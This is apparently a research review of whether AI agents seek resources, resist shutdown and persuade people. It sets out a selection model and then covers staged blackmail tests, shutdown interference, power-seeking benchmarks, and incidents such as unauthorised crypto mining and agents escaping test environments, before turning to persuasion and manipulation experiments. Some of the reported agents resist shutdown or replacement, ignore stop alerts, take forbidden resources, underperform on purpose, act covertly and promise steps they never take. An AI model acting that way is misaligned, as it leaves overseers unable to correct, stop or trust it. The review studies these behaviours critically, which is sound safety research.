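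$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. Here

- $p$ is the chance of a failure in each generation;
- $c$ is the fraction of normal growth that helping costs;
- $h_A$ is the growth factor after a failure that a member achieves by itself;
- $h_H$ is what human help adds to it.

In the example, $p$ and $c$ are both 0.2, $h_A$ is 0.1 and $h_H$ is 0.7, so $f^*$ is about 0.89. A lineage that helps most of the time slightly outgrows one that always helps. $f^*$ falls to zero once $h_A$ reaches 0.875. This threshold is higher than the one in the table because helpful members in the formula repair themselves as well as receiving human help.

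The conditions are much stricter if failures are rarer. With a failure in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, no helpfulness survives once AI systems can do about a fifth as much for their own recovery as people can. Even if AI systems can do nothing for their own recovery, people in the model would have to tell the two kinds apart well enough to restore more than about 85.5% of helpful members and less than 14.5% of self-serving ones.

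### How the advantage could disappear

AI systems could become less dependent on people in two ways. First, a lineage could put resources into its own backups and repairs. It stops helping people altogether once a unit of resources spent this way produces more recovery than a unit spent on people. Second, a lineage could grow in number, which leaves each system with less help if the capacity of human repair crews is fixed. Growth permanently ends helpfulness only if AI can keep growing without people.

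People could also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits from helpful AI, those who leave the checking to others do better than those who check. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as a trait that people inherit, which is the least realistic part of the model. Societies pay for food inspectors out of taxes, so checking doesn't have to depend on an inherited trait. But companies do face this free-rider problem, because each would like its competitors to pay for the testing.

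AI systems may remain somewhat helpful under competition, but not enough to keep people from dying out. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-serving activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. In one set of simulations, AI could recover from failures without people, and the amount of help people could offer depended on how many of them there were. Runs with identical starting conditions ended with people either flourishing or dying out, depending on when failures happened to occur. Early failures benefited people by slowing the growth of AI while human repair capacity caught up. Helpfulness reached the necessary level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, but the parameters were invented, so that percentage is weak evidence about the actual odds.

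In the model, AI systems can't drive the human population to zero if they depend entirely on people to recover from failures. As the number of people falls, they can make fewer repairs, and the AI population collapses before people die out. Butler's reassurance holds in this case, but it guarantees only that some people survive.

Penalties are another option. In the model, they can favour real helpfulness even when control is imperfect, which qualifies the warning that imperfect control selects for escape. Suppose that real helpfulness reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it by 15% and escaping control by 20%, and that people misjudge one system in ten. Penalties that remove between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth then favour real helpfulness. Under weaker penalties, self-serving systems still grow faster. Stronger penalties favour faking, because honest systems are sometimes punished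 by mistake and good fakers never are. Similarly, when researchers penalised models in training for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure taught the models to conceal it. Because harsher penalties alone can make things worse, faking and escape also need to be made harder, for example through better testing and security.

The effect of penalties fades once people stop applying them, unless something else still rewards helpfulness. If helping people shrinks an AI lineage by 5% per generation relative to a self-serving one, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the helpful lineage falls to about 8% of its original relative size in that time.

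Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows how often whole lineages will fail or how well people will tell helpful systems from the rest. They also assume that members of a lineage act independently, though copies of one model may well behave alike. Most of their results assume that AI behaviour adapts immediately to whatever selection favours. In three cases where they simulated the adjustment, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations. At two generations a year, that is 300 years or more, though, as with Ely and Szentes's machines, adjustment would be much faster if the systems copied themselves quickly.

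## Do today's AI agents seek resources or protect themselves?

Instrumental convergence and selection both give reasons to expect AI agents to gather resources and avoid shutdown, but only under assumptions that today's agents may not meet. Researchers have therefore begun to test agents directly. Most of these tests measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. Many test for self-preservation, which means that a system acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement or retraining, whether or not it wants to live.

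### Staged crises

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that tested AI agents in staged crises. As Chin (2026) describes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's emails. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made the blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

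The researchers had deliberately removed the milder options. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that this left a harmful act as the only way for the agent to keep pursuing its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival.

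Models may also notice that they are being tested. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The runs were grouped by what the model said, so its belief may not have caused the difference. But if it did, low rates of blackmail in tests are weak evidence that a model would behave well in real situations.

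Chin reports that Anthropic later cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. But Anthropic also found other misbehaviour in similar high-pressure tests, such as secretly tampering with code, so a model can stop failing one well-known test without becoming safe in general.

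Palisade Research ran a simpler test, giving models a series of maths problems and warning them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Much of its resistance seems to have come from unclear priorities. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time after Palisade made the instruction clearer and stronger.

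### Ordinary work

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI models seek power during routine work. The researchers put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them jobs such as setting up a user account or finding the program that was slowing the machine down. None of the jobs required extra power, but it would have been useful. For example, while creating an account with limited rights, a model could also give itself full control of the machine. The researchers counted it as power-seeking if a model took privileges or resources the job didn't need, hid its actions, or arranged to stay on the system.

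Each of the seven models worked through ten jobs in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs. In two of the conditions, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Another AI model judged the records and flagged 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed on 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five models were all below 2%. The threat of termination didn't raise the average rate. The uncorrected rate was 2% with neither the threat nor a notice about cheating, and 1% with the threat alone.

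Even Gemini's 5.56% partly reflects confusion. Gemini could see the names of upcoming jobs and often started on them before anyone had assigned them, guessing at what they involved. This is overstepping, but it resembles overeagerness more than an attempt to gain power.

The judge could recognise blatant cases. When Azarm and colleagues told a model outright to gather privileges and keep going after a stop signal, the judge flagged all 40 runs. It is less clear how many subtle cases it missed. The reviewers checked a sample of the 2,749 jobs that the judge had passed, found nothing wrong, and assumed the rest were fine. If they had checked 100, for example, the judge could still have missed cases in about 3% of the jobs it passed. That would be about 80 jobs, twice the 40 confirmed cases.

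More worryingly, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Gemini's confusion may explain part of this difference, but people increasingly give agents long and difficult jobs.

Some models also refused to stop. Partway through the task, the researchers sent the agent a security alert with the correct verification code and an instruction to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. Claude's stated reason was that an attacker could have copied the code from its earlier instructions. Rejecting the alert would be useful against a real attacker, but in an emergency it would leave the operator unable to stop the agent this way. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, so the power-seeking rates don't include them.

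### Decisions about the agent itself

Zhang and colleagues tested agents in 142 scenarios where serving people would mean the agent lost something. In each, a simulated person asks the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or give up computing power. In one scenario, an agent working in a hospital pharmacy finds that its own dose checks have been faulty. It should file a safety report, but the report will get it deactivated.

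Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 of these episodes. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall figure includes agents that protested and then complied, but in 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the agent never did what the person needed.

Some of the cases are debatable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as a delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior is harder to excuse, because it acted covertly in 55% of its cases and directly interfered with the process in 46%.

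Agents resisted most when they had to give up access or compute, which is the result most relevant to competition for resources. They resisted in 69% of those episodes, and all 15 models did so at least some of the time. Their rate of resistance to shutdown requests, the focus of earlier studies, was near the middle of the nine types of decision tested. But the benchmark has only 46 basic scenarios, about five per type, so one or two unusual scenarios could change the 69% figure substantially.

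The agents most often explained their behavior by citing what would happen to them (37% of cases), ahead of the needs of the task (30%) and the interests of other people (19%). An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be harmed. Agents appeared to protect themselves when taking a knowledge test. They gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when nothing depended on the score.

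By contrast, agents that had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted more often when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes (54% of episodes, versus 10% otherwise). A conscientious employee might also object to deleting the notes, but Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as resisting only if it kept or copied the memory, because it could have told the person about the notes instead.

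A person who reads only the conversation would miss much of this. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did.

### Why one test finds so much more than the other

| | SysAdmin | SURVAIVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Routine jobs on a computer system | A decision that would cost the agent something |
| What counts | Going beyond what the job needs | Objecting, stalling, deceiving or blocking |
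| Refusing an order to stop | Scored separately | Included |
| Unit | One job in a run of ten | One whole conversation |
| Models | Seven | Fifteen, none of them the same |
| Range across models | 0% to 5.56% | 4% to 64% |

The situation probably matters most, since an agent that never takes extra resources might still resist being replaced. An agent in SysAdmin can do its work well without taking anything extra, while one in SURVAIVAL has to accept a loss. Zhang and colleagues also made the basic scenarios as tempting as they could, for instance by making deletion permanent and having nobody review what the agent did. When they replaced deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%.

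An agent that does nothing can't score for power-seeking in SysAdmin. In nearly all SURVAIVAL scenarios, however, the agent has to take the required step itself, so doing nothing can count as self-preservation. The judges tried to separate self-preservation from general carelessness, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent cases come from limited ability, such as when an agent ends a conversation too early.

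The scoring widens the gap further. The 40 confirmed cases in SysAdmin occurred in at most 40 of its 280 ten-job runs, so the average could be as high as 14% counted by run, compared with 1.4% counted by job. Adding the refusals to stop would put Claude Opus 4.6 above 60%, close to the top of the SURVAIVAL range.

The two benchmarks have no models in common, so differences between models could also contribute. But newer models are not always worse. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the most recent in SURVAIVAL and have some of the lowest rates.

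The two results are compatible because agents seldom seek extra resources during routine work but often try to keep what they already have. Keeping resources could also lead to accumulation. If an agent kept the access it got for each job after that job ended, it would eventually have far more than it needed, even if it never sought extra access.

### Agents that share scarce resources

Unlike these tests, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put agents in competition with one another, in a simulated world where they use up energy every turn and die when it runs out. The prompt didn't tell them to survive. When two agents had little energy left and no source of more, GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its own in 83%. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17% when the prompt described the situation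 as a game. The published averages imply only six trials per condition, so attacks fell from five to one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave agents a way to survive by taking power that people needed. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, and each agent used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a small shared battery or tap the city's grid, which the prompt described as forbidden because it supplied hospitals and homes. Among the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid, while Qwen 2.5 72B did so 31.3 times per run when power was scarce.

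Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment shows that some models ignore an explicit ban, and a warning that people will be harmed, when these get in the way of an assigned goal. They discuss the results in terms of survival instincts and baseline behaviour, but the experiment can't show that models develop a drive to survive, because the prompt told each agent that its "primary goal is to survive by maintaining your personal power".

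One finding is more convincing. In the version with plentiful power, every agent started with 30 units and needed only 12.5 to last to the end, but Qwen's agents tapped the grid 19.7 times per run, over a total of 52 turns. They took far more than they needed to survive, which fits the definition of power-seeking. However, an agent could have read "maintaining your personal power" as an instruction to keep its power level high.

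Prompts can affect whether a group of agents survives. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to earn resources to stay alive, and used prompts to change the agents' values. When the researchers removed benevolence, the population quickly collapsed.

Agents can also overwhelm a shared resource without being greedy. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small language models repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve only some of them, like seven electric cars near two chargers. They could see how many had tried in recent rounds but didn't know the capacity. Populations of varied models that adapted to their results caused more overloads than the simplest population when there was room for fewer than about half of the models, but hardly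 any when there was more room. The most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in about 92% of rounds when there was room for only one model.

The comparison favours the simple agents, because Johnson built them to try at the right average rate. With two chargers, each tries in two rounds out of seven, which causes an overload about 32% of the time. The other agents lacked this information. The language models only predicted the next number in a sequence, while separate code turned the predictions into decisions and did the learning. The study therefore gives no evidence about what AI agents seek. It shows that badly coordinated agents can overload a resource that people may also depend on. A booking system could largely prevent this.

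### Cases outside staged tests

The clearest reported case of an agent diverting resources involves ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that ROME used some of the computing power meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to instrumental convergence.

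ROME's behaviour is the closest match so far to the claim that agents will seek more resources than they start with. But it is hard to see how the coins would have helped it in training, and mining them took computing power away from that training. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of learning to use tools. One unexplained episode isn't enough to show whether an agent was pursuing money as a means to something else.

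Agents have also overstepped on behalf of their users. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's AI assistant got around a booking system's limits to reserve him places in popular fitness classes. The agent was competing with other customers on a small scale, but it was doing so for its owner.

In 2026, several companies' tests of AI agents affected real systems outside the tests. Agents at OpenAI escaped from a closed test environment and attacked outside systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists resource acquisition among the warning signs in this case, but also describes a model fixated on solving one internal challenge. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.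 That is about one per 47,000 runs, though most of the runs probably gave Claude no opportunity to do so. The causes differed from those at OpenAI, since Anthropic had accidentally connected its tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

*CheatBench* (2026) treats cases like these as reward gaming, in which training rewards high scores and agents learn to get them in ways their developers didn't intend. This explanation doesn't require agents to have a general tendency to gather resources. It fits the OpenAI case well but fits ROME's mining rather badly.

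METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of the incidents, the agent overstepped its task and tried to hide it, but no agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were. It also depends on what companies choose to publish. Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's own reports, which may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models behave.

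### How good is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation, deception and the ability to make copies of oneself. Three of them scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting a decision that an agent hands back as self-preservation raises this kind of doubt.
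- Content validity is about whether a test covers the whole property. The two self-preservation studies in the review put agents under a sudden threat, and neither tested whether agents quietly acquire resources.
- External validity is about whether the results would hold elsewhere, for example in a real company with staff who answer back.

None of the studies got the top score for external validity. Uuk and colleagues judged six of the eight properties, including self-preservation, "weakly plausible", and gave loss of control overall the same rating. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory, and the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances.

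"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Weak evidence that something exists is different from evidence that it doesn't. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. A good test might find the tendency in 90% of the models that have it and raise a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. A negative result from that test would be real evidence of absence and should lower your estimate to about 10%. A poor test might give a positive result for 30% of the models that have the tendency and 20% of those that don't. A positive result should raise your estimate only to 60%, and a negative one should lower it only to 47%.

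Most of the studies in the review are more like the poor test. Better tests of the most dangerous behaviours may be hard to run, because a realistic test of whether an agent would take over other people's computers could do real damage. The choice of studies may also have made the evidence look stronger than it is, because Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential work, and striking positive findings attract more attention than tests that find nothing.

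The review covers only models released up to mid-2025 and doesn't include SysAdmin or SURVAIVAL. Its finding on situational awareness may be out of date. In 95% of SURVAIVAL episodes, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and it still showed self-preservation in 29% of those episodes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 98% and 48%, so recognising a test didn't reliably make either model behave well.

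## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

An AI agent that tried to get more compute, or to avoid a shutdown, would usually need a person to approve the purchase, share the password or leave the machine running. The argument's fifth step is that influencing people would be an easy way to get this help. Researchers have now tested AI systems' ability to change people's minds in well over 100,000 conversations.

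### Five kinds of influence

Suppose an AI agent is trying to get a manager to renew a contract for servers. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish several ways it could go about this:

- Rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons that the manager can examine. The agent presents accurate figures on what the servers cost and earn.
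- Manipulation gets around the manager's reasoning or weakens it. The agent plays on the manager's fear of taking the blame for an outage.
- Deception, a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. The agent invents a rival customer for the same servers.
- Coercion forcibly restricts the manager's options. The agent threatens to delete the company's records unless the manager signs.
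- Nudging changes how a choice looks but leaves every option open. The agent sends a renewal form with "yes" already ticked.

People disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins, partly because they disagree about whether manipulation has to do harm. Suppose someone exaggerates the dangers of smoking to get a friend to quit. By Akbulut and colleagues' definition, this is manipulation because it interferes with the friend's reasoning, even if the friend lives longer as a result. But *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the same research, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which would exclude the friend's case.

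It is also hard to tell which appeals weaken a person's reasoning. Fear is a sensible response to real danger, so an appeal to fear is manipulative only if it is excessive, which is a matter of judgement. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear-cut examples, where experts had supplied the answers, but matched human raters on only 57% of borderline ones. On a small sample of the borderline replies, experts and laypeople agreed with each other no more than expected by chance.

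### Gemini against a set of cards

The DeepMind study involved 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, investment and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on whether to support a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. Then they either chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with written arguments. Both the chats and the cards favoured one side.

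The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in every chat, such as getting the participant to support the policy. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and got a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, invest a further $1, ask to speak to an adviser, or trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up, but participants learned this only at the end.

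The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 327 people switched away from the fund they had first favoured and 175 didn't. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.44,$$

which corresponds to 65% of people switching instead of 35%. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini did no better than the cards. In the table, "strengthened" means that a person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured. A dagger marks results that differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain.

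| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| Opinion switched | Manipulate | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | Manipulate | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
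| Gave up or risked money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

Gemini changed what people did less than what they thought. In finance, 62% of people invested some of their bonus after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 52% after reading the cards. About 39% signed the policy petition after talking to the version with only a hidden goal, compared with 34% after reading the cards.

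Gemini's odds ratios were far higher in finance than in health, and much of the gap comes from the cards. The manipulative version strengthened the opinions of 49% of people in finance and 59% in health. The cards did so for 17% in finance and 58% in health, so Gemini barely outperformed them there. The finance cards gave analysts' views, whereas the health cards quoted people who had supposedly tried the supplements, and participants may have found these testimonials more convincing. Participants also rated Gemini as less knowledgeable about health, at around 3 out of 5 compared with more than 4 in finance, and found it more repetitive on that topic. Akbulut and colleagues suspect this is because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

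The researchers checked only the policy chats for manipulative tactics. These appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The two versions didn't differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change of opinion, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were correlated with more. These correlations may not reflect the tactics' effects, since Gemini might have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting.

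The results also varied by country. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely than others to act on their opinions, although their opinions strengthened less.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Some of Gemini's lead over the cards probably came from the conversation itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a chat with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data, from more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions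 by about 9 points out of 100.

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why some models were more persuasive than others. Personalisation, in which a model tailors its arguments to what it knows about someone, added less than half a point on average, although many people worry about it. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Later training made more difference, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

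Training for persuasion can also work on small models. In one method, a small open model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. Safeguards on a developer's largest models therefore wouldn't stop someone from building a persuasive system from a smaller one.

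The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling, moral appeals and several other persuasion techniques from psychology. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. A model that has to produce 20 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Falsehoods didn't seem to be what changed people's minds, because telling a model to make things up gave it no measurable advantage. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the research, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

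When an AI makes 20 claims in nine minutes, persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Each claim on its own appeals to the reader's reason, but hardly anyone can check that many so quickly, so the conversation as a whole may overwhelm the reader's judgement.

Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern before the 2024 US presidential election, when they paired 2,306 US citizens with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and that the effects were roughly four times those of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland and still visible a month later, according to Scientific American. *AI can change political opinions*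 (Petrova, 2025) reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts. Accuracy was again a problem, and Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots arguing for right-wing positions made more inaccurate claims, although they were told to be truthful.

### Compared with people who were paid to persuade

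An AI system would add little to the persuasion people already face if it were no more persuasive than a salesperson. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders using a quiz. The main experiment had 1,242 participants. Claude and the human persuaders each tried to talk quiz takers into a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

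| Who gave advice | Score when advised to pick the right answer | Score when advised to pick the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered people's accuracy twice as much as the human persuaders did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive as the human persuaders overall but better at convincing people of wrong answers. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question.

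These human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited more skilled persuaders and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Across almost 19,000 text conversations, the AI models moved opinions by an average of about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for untrained people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

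Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, still about 4 below the AI's.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed. Normally, it wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. So its advantage seems to come more from volume than from insight into people, and might be much smaller in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. The canvassers in particular may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type.

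Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

Other comparisons are less favourable to AI, or less informative. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, though results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the format of the conversation. This is consistent with newer models being more persuasive than people in long chats. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that four AI models were all more persuasive than a human advocate on immigration, but the human appeared only in a 30-to-60-second video and couldn't respond.

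AI can also get people to act. In an experiment with eight real UK petitions, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizeable effects on whether people signed. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

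### From paid volunteers to ordinary users

All of these researchers paid people to take part, and most of the conversations were short. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign. Nobody argued the other side during the conversations, whereas in an election a voter might hear from both parties' chatbots, and the effects could largely cancel out.

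Campaign researchers have long been sceptical about mass persuasion. One analysis of 59 randomised experiments found that political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience, and another of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact changed hardly anyone's vote in general elections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which cites both analyses, provides the best evidence so far on what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

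Velez and colleagues built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these had a single openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

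The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open chat shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open chat persuaded 21 people in 100, and the covert persuasion about one, which is too few to distinguish from none.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many links to work and money. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, but 40% of these users still never saw a mention.

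Rarity doesn't fully explain why the covert arguments had less effect. Among people who received them, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the open chat's. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open chat, and their effects had time to wear off before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument within a day of that survey, the estimate was 0.14, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as causal.

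A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. Even this restrained version made users rate the assistant as more biased and left them less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found a further drawback in an experiment where ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. The model was less convincing when people thought it was partisan.

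However, the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and someone might rely on one assistant for years. People who trusted the assistant beforehand did shift more (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance. The number of users matters too. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week in September 2026. Such conversations are rare for any one user, but more than a billion people now use AI, and 0.5% of a billion conversations would be five million. Small average effects could also decide a close election. If 10 million voters all used the same assistant, a shift of one percentage point would be 100,000 votes.

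Most persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again, typically after ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI system would have to keep talking to people to maintain its effect on public opinion.

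An AI system wouldn't need to have a lasting effect on someone to get a single decision from them. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how people responded to a new request for donations, but Save the Children already had the money from the first one. An agent that needed a manager to approve more servers would likewise need to convince the manager only once. It could also raise the subject itself, because the servers would be part of its job.

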